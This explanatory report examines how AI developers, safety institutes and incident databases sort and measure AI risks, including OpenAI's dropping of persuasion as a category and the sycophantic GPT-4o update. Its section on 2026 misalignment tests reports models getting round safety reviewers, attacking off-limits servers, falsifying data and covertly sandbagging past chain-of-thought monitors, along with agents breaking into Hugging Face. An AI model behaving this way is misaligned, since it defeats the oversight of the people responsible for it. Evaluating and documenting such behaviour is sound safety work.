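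Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading some key risk areas and excluding others. OpenAI can answer that it moved persuasion elsewhere. According to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it now handles persuasion through its written rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of people who use its products for influence operations. These may well be better tools against a propaganda campaign, because a single persuasive post looks much the same whether an honest campaigner or a foreign intelligence service ordered it. Only the pattern across many accounts reveals the intelligence service's involvement.

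However, OpenAI can see that pattern only once people are using the model. Investigators can ban the accounts behind a campaign, but they can't warn the company before a release that a model has become far more persuasive than any human. If OpenAI had kept persuasion as a Research Category, it would at least have committed to finding out whether a model had become that persuasive.

### How other companies sort the same risks

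*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, divides the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, had argued with David Krueger about the word "accident". The paper defines a mistake as harm that the AI system did not know it was causing, while a misaligned system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. When the hospital's agent deleted the records, it made a mistake if it did not know what was in the folder, but it was misaligned if it knew and deleted them anyway.

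Shah and his colleagues focused on harm serious enough to damage humanity as a whole, and mainly on misuse and misalignment. They expected ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and thought structural risks would need changes to norms and institutions that no technical method can supply. This is an honest way to limit a research paper, but it also shows how a label can shift responsibility for a risk to others, in this case to institutions that may not exist.

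Google DeepMind sets out its rules for releases in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added such a level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. In April 2026 the company also introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

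Google DeepMind and OpenAI had much the same science available but reached opposite decisions about roughly the same danger, perhaps partly because they described it differently. Google DeepMind treated manipulation as a form of misuse, something a person does with a model, which made it look like a risk a company can test for. OpenAI described persuasion as a problem for society.

Other companies' lists vary too:

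- Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.
- xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. As a condition of release, a model had to lie in fewer than half the cases of MASK, a benchmark that puts pressure on a model to contradict what it believes. Anyone can check such a number, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and lying under pressure is a distant proxy for whether people can still shut a system down.
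- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the promise to do this unilaterally and undertook to publish regular risk reports instead.

The list of categories is only part of a framework. As Anthropic's revision shows, a company can track a danger carefully and still reserve the right to go ahead with a release.

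### What changes when the law supplies the categories

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the code of practice under the EU AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic risk" in another sense, to cover both catastrophic risks under the Californian law and systemic risks under the EU Act.

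The two documents set very different bars. The Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The new document includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed 200 people would be severe enough for the legal document but not for OpenAI's own framework. The legal categories are broader as well:

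| Risk | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | Three tiers of capability |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Named, but OpenAI is still developing threat models |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | Part of "loss of control" |
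| Autonomy, sandbagging, evading safeguards | Research Categories | Part of "loss of control", with exploratory tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Left out | Named, with no tiers |

For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the top two tiers closely follow the old definitions of High and Critical, so the legal document mostly renames existing thresholds. Loss of control becomes its own category. Its highest tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and that nobody can reliably monitor.

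The law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's document, but a year after dropping persuasion, the company still had no level of manipulative ability at which it would hold a model back. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but for manipulation it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". It repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

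### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a risk that fell between categories is the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update. OpenAI began to roll out the update on 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing version 2 of its framework, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

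During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and some other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

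Before the launch, OpenAI ran safety tests whose results could stop the release, and these looked mostly for direct harm by a malicious user. It also tested how the model answered people in high-stakes situations, such as those asking about suicide. OpenAI had tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and some of the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance.

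Here the label "misuse" visibly affected what could stop a release. When ChatGPT encourages someone to act on a delusion, the model is malfunctioning, and the user is neither misusing it nor malicious. OpenAI had reserved most of its power to block a launch for cases of misuse. The Preparedness Framework would hardly have helped, since it applies to changes that might push a model over a threshold of dangerous capability, and this update mainly changed the model's manner. Keeping persuasion as a Tracked Category probably wouldn't have helped either, because persuasion tests measure whether a model can change someone's mind, and this model was too ready to agree.

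Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but it did well on the automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was a particularly poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users approved of the model, and training had already pushed the model towards winning their approval. A more sycophantic model could therefore be expected to do well on it.

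OpenAI then changed its rules and promised to treat four aspects of everyday behaviour (hallucination, deception, reliability and personality) as reasons to block a launch, even if it had only proxy measures or testers' impressions to go on. Seventeen days earlier, it had made measurability a condition for tracking a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI then added new tests. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reported a sycophancy score roughly a third of GPT-4o's. In October the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. By September 2026 it was testing Astra for factual errors and false claims about its own work, and in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. But Astra's system card has no section on sycophancy or persuasion. It also doesn't specify a score on any of these behavioural tests that would have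 stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell how firmly OpenAI is keeping its promise.

### Which comes first, the label or the test?

A company may leave a risk out of its main categories because nobody knows how to measure it. The label is then a result of the measurement problem, and changing it would achieve little. This seems to be the case for nuclear weapons and self-replication, which OpenAI said it moved because threat models were immature or it lacked access to classified information.

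By contrast, OpenAI had tests for persuasion and removed the category anyway, either on grounds of severity or because it considered the problem a societal one. Sycophancy can't have been very hard to measure either, since OpenAI reported a test for it within four months of the failed update. The release process had no step at which such a result would count toward the decision, and OpenAI added one only after an embarrassing failure.

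How well a risk can be measured also depends partly on how much effort a company puts into measuring it. To judge whether a model is Critical in biology, OpenAI has commissioned or adapted some very indirect tests. In one, the model has to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will mutate over 30 days. OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for several of these tests is difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It accepts rough proxies and uncertain thresholds because it takes biological weapons seriously. With similar effort, it could presumably have set a rough threshold for manipulation. So a risk outside the main categories attracts less work on tests, and the lack of good tests then becomes a reason to keep it outside.

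A few decisions, most of them by one company, are limited evidence. Manipulation is also evidence against giving labels too much weight, because the 2026 legal category had not yet led to a test.

### Misalignment tests in 2026

Misalignment provides the strongest evidence that companies also measure risks outside their main categories. Version 2 has no Tracked Category for misalignment, and most of the warning signs for it are Research Categories. AI Lab Watch noted that the 2023 framework had a single sentence on the subject. Yet Astra's system card has two long sections on alignment and the monitoring of misaligned behaviour. The results below compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in situations that testers designed to elicit misbehaviour.

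| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an AI safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Took a destructive action in simulated office work | 2.9% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

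A destructive action in office work closely resembles the case of the hospital's folder. OpenAI measures harm of that size even though it is far below the severe-harm threshold.

OpenAI also let outside groups test Astra and published their findings. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing false identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Apollo Research, which ran the test of falsified data, warned that the low rates it found were not substantial evidence either way. It had only three days for testing, and at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning showed that it was aware of being tested in about half the samples.

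Some of this testing did result from a Tracked Category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category in version 2 that triggers safeguards against misalignment, because a model that is good at hacking could get past OpenAI's own controls. Once Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI had to consider what the model might do unprompted as well as what criminals might do with it. The rest resulted in large part from an accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by building the test with the off-limits server and tightening its controls on training and testing.

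The least reassuring results concern monitoring. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Researchers told the models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

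Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, is only a Research Category, but a model that was good at it could make itself look safe in all three Tracked Categories. Every biology score in the first table assumes that the model was trying, or that OpenAI could tell when it wasn't. OpenAI found no sign that Astra sandbags without instructions, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is not reassuring, because the combination to fear is a model that misbehaves less often while getting better at hiding misbehaviour.

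Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required a model like Astra to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. The system card does not give the pass marks for these evaluations, though it gives a threshold for nearly every biology score. OpenAI also writes that it will not accept further deterioration in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it has not published, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

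## Where does the wider effort to test AI systems go?

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on testing, and they almost never break the spending down by risk. Anyone can look up Astra's score on virology troubleshooting, but not how many people OpenAI assigns to testing for biological weapons risks or for manipulation.

Researchers have tried to find out where the effort goes by counting the risks that developers mention, the questions in benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), research papers, staff, computing power and grants. These proxy measures disagree. By some counts, hardly anyone tests for loss of control, but by another, companies focus so much on what a model might do that they neglect the harm their products do today.

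### What developers write about their own models

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, where anyone can share a model. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias and similar topics, and found them in 64,116 cards, or 14%. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the site's template blank. That left 9,668 cards to study, about 2% of those collected.

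GPT-4o then extracted 37,401 mentions of risks as short phrases and sorted them into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. It classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept only answers it gave at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks, it agreed with human coders 84% of the time. Rao and colleagues compared the developers' risks with those in the repository, which represent researchers' concerns, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports.

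| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system safety, failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

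The developers' 81% consists of 44% for discrimination and toxicity and 37% for "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Nearly all of the second category concerns models that aren't capable or robust enough, such as one that can't cope with texts longer than 128 tokens (about 100 words), though its name might suggest that developers worry a great deal about safety. The same category includes "AI pursuing its own goals", the subcategory closest to loss of control, which makes up less than 1% of developers' mentions and less than 1% of incidents. Researchers gave slightly more attention to this subcategory and to a neighbouring one on lack of transparency, at 2.6%.

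This is weak evidence of neglect. Most models on Hugging Face are small, and many are adapted from other models. A model that sorts restaurant reviews has no goals, so its developer is right not to mention them. The cards also date from 2024, before companies deployed AI agents on long tasks, and the site does not host the main models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The record of incidents can't include catastrophes that haven't happened.

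Copying also distorts the shares. The comparison uses all 37,401 mentions, including duplicates, so a paragraph that hundreds of developers copied from a popular model counts hundreds of times.

The gap in malicious use, 4% against 22%, is harder to dismiss. Developers mostly describe what their model gets wrong and seldom what people might do with it. Rao and colleagues suggest this is because developers find human behaviour hard to predict. That is plausible, but fraud with fake faces and voices was foreseeable by 2024.

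### Counting benchmark questions

The EU's code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. It names four risks that count as "systemic" under the Act: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well popular benchmarks cover these risks.

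The researchers reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, chose five benchmarks these companies used and added a newer one, for a total of 194,955 questions. Experts labelled 597 of the questions according to the abilities and tendencies each one tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the whole set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The researchers then decided which abilities and tendencies contribute to which of the four risks, because the code doesn't specify this.

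The last column of the table below counts only questions about the dangerous ability itself. For loss of control, the abilities are evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
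| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 |

Manipulation has the largest share of the test questions, though a year later OpenAI still had no level of manipulation risk that would hold back a model. The share is so high because Prandi and colleagues count hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. More than 100,000 of the questions concern hallucination, and most of those come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. But getting the date of a treaty wrong isn't manipulation. Only 642 questions, a third of 1% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

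The figure for loss of control is also inflated. Of its 844 questions, 813 are about misalignment and 31 are about other topics. Most of the misalignment questions test whether a model knows the ethical theories covered in a philosophy exam.

The general benchmarks that companies like to cite were close to useless for judging catastrophic risk, but companies also used other tests for it. Prandi and colleagues list a biosecurity test from SecureBio that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, though it isn't among their six benchmarks. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests from groups such as Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They argue that evidence outside the public system can't support public accountability. That is a good reason to set such tests aside when asking whether a company can show that it complies with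 the law, but not when asking where the testing effort goes.

The number of questions is also an odd measure of effort, because Astra's 29-hour attack on a web browser, supervised by experts, might count as one question, the same as a question in a geography quiz.

Later studies found better coverage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (May 2026) covers 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and finds that most risk categories now have at least one benchmark mainly devoted to them. The gaps it identifies are narrower. For example, no benchmark tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its software summarises the record of a long job to save space. An administrator at the hospital might tell the agent to leave patient records alone, and a summary made a few hours later might omit the instruction.

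In September, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) assembled 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and grouped them under the code's four risks, including loss of control. It used benchmarks chosen for their relevance, while Prandi and colleagues used ones that companies commonly cite. Comparing the two counts shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, but it can't show how fast coverage grew.

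### What company researchers study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, that AI companies' safety and reliability research is increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They base this on 1,178 safety and reliability papers, which they identified among 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025.

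The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for areas of everyday use they consider high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, hallucination and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with any of these, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Six company papers covered behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

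Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology. They think writers on existential risk convinced companies that the danger lies in the model itself, so companies study models in the laboratory and pay little attention to the people who use them. If they are right, companies do not treat catastrophe as a side effect, and their interest in it may even displace research on actual side effects.

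The counts are limited evidence. An alignment paper may not be about catastrophe, because companies use the same methods to train chatbots to follow instructions, and those methods made several companies' products successful. The study also leaves out system cards, where OpenAI published most of the Astra results. A keyword search will also miss a paper about lonely users if it never uses words like "addictive".

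Company reports do support the complaint about everyday harm. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 later evaluations, mostly by outsiders. The developers reported little about bias and environmental impact, and less over time. Outsiders covered bias more thoroughly, but they can't find out how much electricity a training run used or what a company paid its content moderators. In interviews, developers indicated that they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped win customers or satisfied a rule.

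In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents for seven families of models from 2022 to 2025. Cybersecurity and CBRN weapons received more attention in 2024 and 2025, but the documents rarely addressed deskilling (losing an ability by leaving the work to AI) or addiction. They also searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences. In 2025, about 2,000 of some 18,000 articles concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with effects on people's thinking or mental health.

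### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Computing power ("compute") should be a better measure of effort than papers, because it is expensive and a company can't use the same chips for two things at once. OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, announced a team to work out how to control it, and promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

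OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024, less than a year after it began and after both its leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. Managers reviewed compute budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

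One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023. The promise might have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The 20% was also based only on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company later had 1,000 units, even the most generous reading would have been 2% of its compute. OpenAI also promised the compute for the problem of aligning superintelligence, and it expected "many teams" to contribute to that, so it could have counted other teams' work as well.

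In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. That share would fit the slowest of the three schedules, but OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year. The sources' accounts of refused requests are better evidence of low priority than any percentage, because a company that planned to deliver most of the compute later would have had little reason to keep turning down a team that had so little.

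Staff numbers are another possible proxy for effort. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including its co-founder John Schulman. But Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, a rival, so the departures are weak evidence about the industry's total effort.

The 20% figure came up again in August 2026, this time as the approximate increase in compute costs from OpenAI's new monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to expand monitoring, security and alignment research after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face and Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

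Monitoring doesn't fulfil OpenAI's promise, because it catches misbehaviour by agents the company already has, while the 2023 team was supposed to find ways to control systems that don't exist yet. Still, the two figures suggest what makes a company spend. A warning about extinction led to a pledge that the team could not enforce, while the large running cost followed an actual break-in and involved a risk that already had a category and a threshold.

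Grants are easier to trace, because charities and governments usually announce them. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners started a £15 million fund for alignment research. Both sums are small next to the billions of dollars a leading AI company spends on computing each year, so the best-documented spending is probably a small part of the total.

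### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also form a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

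On catastrophic risk, he was mostly right. The institute's research agenda, published later that year, still included alignment, autonomous systems and the control of untrustworthy models. The £15 million fund and the hacking exercises in which Astra attacked outside targets both came after the name change. The institute went on studying AI systems that cause trouble by themselves, although "security" usually suggests a human enemy. It also kept studying how AI influences people, but it no longer studied bias, which had been part of its earlier work on "societal impacts".

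The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The government told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and its examples included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not loss of control. CAISI would also look for hidden dangers in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The "demonstrable" standard, rather like OpenAI's rule that a risk must be measurable, favours dangers that testers can already show in a laboratory.

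That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found them less capable than American models and much easier for an attacker to hijack. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims that favour the Chinese Communist Party. A test for political bias might have seemed out of place at an institute whose minister had just complained about censorship, but it was acceptable as a test for foreign influence.

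The new names explain little of these changes. In both countries, ministers changed the priorities and the name at the same time, and the new name mainly reflected a decision they had already made. A name may still have some effect later, when officials choose whom to hire or which proposals to fund, but the published programmes aren't enough to separate that effect from the effect of the ministers' instructions.

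### Neglect, or only what is easy to count?

Ease of measurement doesn't explain all the gaps. Hacking is among the easiest dangers to test, because a model either gets into a computer or it doesn't, yet Prandi and colleagues' collection contained only 31 questions about it. Companies tested hacking in other ways, which a count of quiz questions doesn't include.

Ease of measurement probably explains more in the case of dependence on chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that a toxic message is recognisable from its text, whereas dependence develops over many conversations. They also think researchers prefer subjects where they can expect quick progress and a publication. They admit that their list of reasons rests heavily on their own perception, but it fits the GPT-4o episode, after which OpenAI soon found ways to test for sycophancy and emotional reliance. Dependence was therefore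 hard to measure, but companies had also made little effort to measure it.

The evidence of neglect is strongest for the effects of AI products on their users, where different methods agree most. Searches of company papers, technical documents and conference proceedings all found very little on addiction and dependence. The counts conflict on catastrophic risk, which is nearly absent from model cards and general benchmarks, while cyberattacks and CBRN weapons have become more prominent in the largest companies' documents. These counts don't show that the industry ignores catastrophe in general. Loss of control may still get too little attention, but much of the work on it takes forms that these studies don't count. For instance, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine alignment, safeguards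 and monitoring from inside the company.

More tests would not necessarily improve our understanding of the worst risks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170, or 81%, test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance. Only two look for dangers that nobody had anticipated. Pass and fail rates are the main or only measure in 79% of the benchmarks. Just 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

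To bring scores closer to real risk, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm. About 5 in 10,000 real requests were of this kind, so it would give a harmful answer about once in 90,000 real requests. It refused 95.1% of test requests involving hate speech, and about 14 in 10,000 real requests were of this kind, so it would give a harmful answer about once in 15,000. On these figures, harmful answers would be about six times as frequent for hate speech as for self-harm, although the two refusal rates are similar.

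On its own, this correction would be misleading for catastrophic risk. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help starting a pandemic, so such requests would rank near the bottom by frequency. Yu and colleagues therefore also want benchmarks to account for severity. Most benchmarks cannot do this and would count a hateful joke and a usable recipe for nerve gas as one failure each.

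## Which AI failures enter incident databases, and under what label?

To find out what AI systems have already done, and not just what tests show they might do, researchers mostly use three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

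All three databases depend heavily on news coverage, but they use different rules to admit and count events. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three to compare incidents with companies' filings to investors. The merged set has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them, more than twice as many as the other two combined.

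### How an event gets in

Volunteers and staff can submit a news report or a court filing to the AIID, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. The current rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editor has to find a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, some harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The AI system need not be the main cause, as long as the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it.

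Reports that don't qualify as incidents can become "issues", the AIID's term for harms that have yet to occur or be detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this category to deal with a backlog, which included at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. Editors were holding these reports until somebody documented the system misidentifying a Palestinian.

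An event counts as "near harm" only if something outside the AI system prevents the harm. It is near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The hospital deletion would probably qualify if a technician restored the patient records in time and somebody made the story public. If the agent's own software had blocked the deletion, the AIID would probably have no record of it.

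By default, Atherton and McGregor also exclude errors that stay inside testing. That is reasonable for a record of harm, but much of the evidence about loss of control comes from tests. The experiment on Astra's covert sandbagging would count as an "issue" at most. The break-in at Hugging Face could qualify as an "incident" because OpenAI's agents got into a real company's systems.

The AIAAIC repository defines an incident as a sudden, publicly known disruption or crisis that caused or could have caused harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The repository also collects issues, and by 2024 it held more than 1,500 entries in total. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) used these entries to develop nine main categories of harm and 69 subcategories in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation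 Harms*. They deliberately focused on near-term risks and documented harms, which leaves little room for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, where AI led to actual harm; hazards, where it plausibly could have; and unrelated events. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if the models find that two of its three articles describe a hazard. The label therefore depends partly on how journalists wrote the story.

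All three databases record events, so they tend to miss harms that build up slowly. Dependence on chatbots is unlikely to appear in them because it doesn't happen on a particular day. The same is true of systemic risks in Bengio and colleagues' sense. The AIID files a study of a general pattern as an "issue" rather than an incident unless someone can identify the individual cases.

### Three million images: one incident or nine?

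In late December 2025, people on the social network X began using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Between 29 December and 9 January, Grok generated and publicly shared around 3 million sexualised images without consent, including 23,000 that probably depicted minors, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). The AIID counts all of this as one incident, while the OECD monitor has at least nine entries about it.

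AIID editors attach later articles, lawsuits and investigations to the incident's existing record. If the same system causes a similar harm again in a similar way, they can list the new event as a "variant" of the first. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event.

The four-day limit can't fully explain the nine entries, since five of them date from 3 to 8 January. The language model that is supposed to group similar events must have kept some of them separate. Some entries do report something new. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), for example, covers tests that Reuters ran after xAI had promised to stop the images. Others cover the same images again because a government had started an investigation. A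 scandal that stays in the news for six weeks can therefore add more to the total than a fatal accident that newspapers report once.

The correct total depends on what is being counted. Someone counting privacy violations would want a number in the millions, while someone counting bad product decisions might want one. Sidhu and colleagues, who compared definitions, categories and reporting rules across the field, list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. They found that some definitions require actual harm while others include potential harm, and that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. They propose monitoring guidelines and a reporting template as a first step.

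### How coding rules decide the totals

Once an event is in a database, maintainers or researchers have to code it, which means assigning it to categories. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository. They left out the OECD monitor because it is automated and, in their view, defines incidents too broadly for their purpose.

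Two researchers recorded up to two harms for each incident and every "failure mode" that contributed to it. They looked for the technical or human problem closest to the harm.

| Stage where the failure arose | Times coded | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
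| Release | 9 | Use that the developer failed to anticipate (6) |

The numbers add up to more than 499 because an incident can have several failure modes. For example, when a lawyer submits a court filing that cites invented cases, Li and colleagues count both a hallucination by the model and improper use by the lawyer, who didn't check them. Allmendinger and colleagues assign each incident only one type of risk, based on the kind of harm. They would probably label this incident false or misleading information, which leaves out the lawyer's part.

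Malicious use accounts for 40% of the incidents, while Li and colleagues coded "failure of safety guardrails" only 13 times. Guardrails may fail more often than this count suggests. The person who makes a deepfake is usually closer to the harm than the company that let the tool make it, so classifying incidents by their closest cause will tend to attribute them to users. Li and colleagues also warn that newspapers may over-report deepfakes, which are sensational, and under-report guardrail problems, which companies have little reason to publicise.

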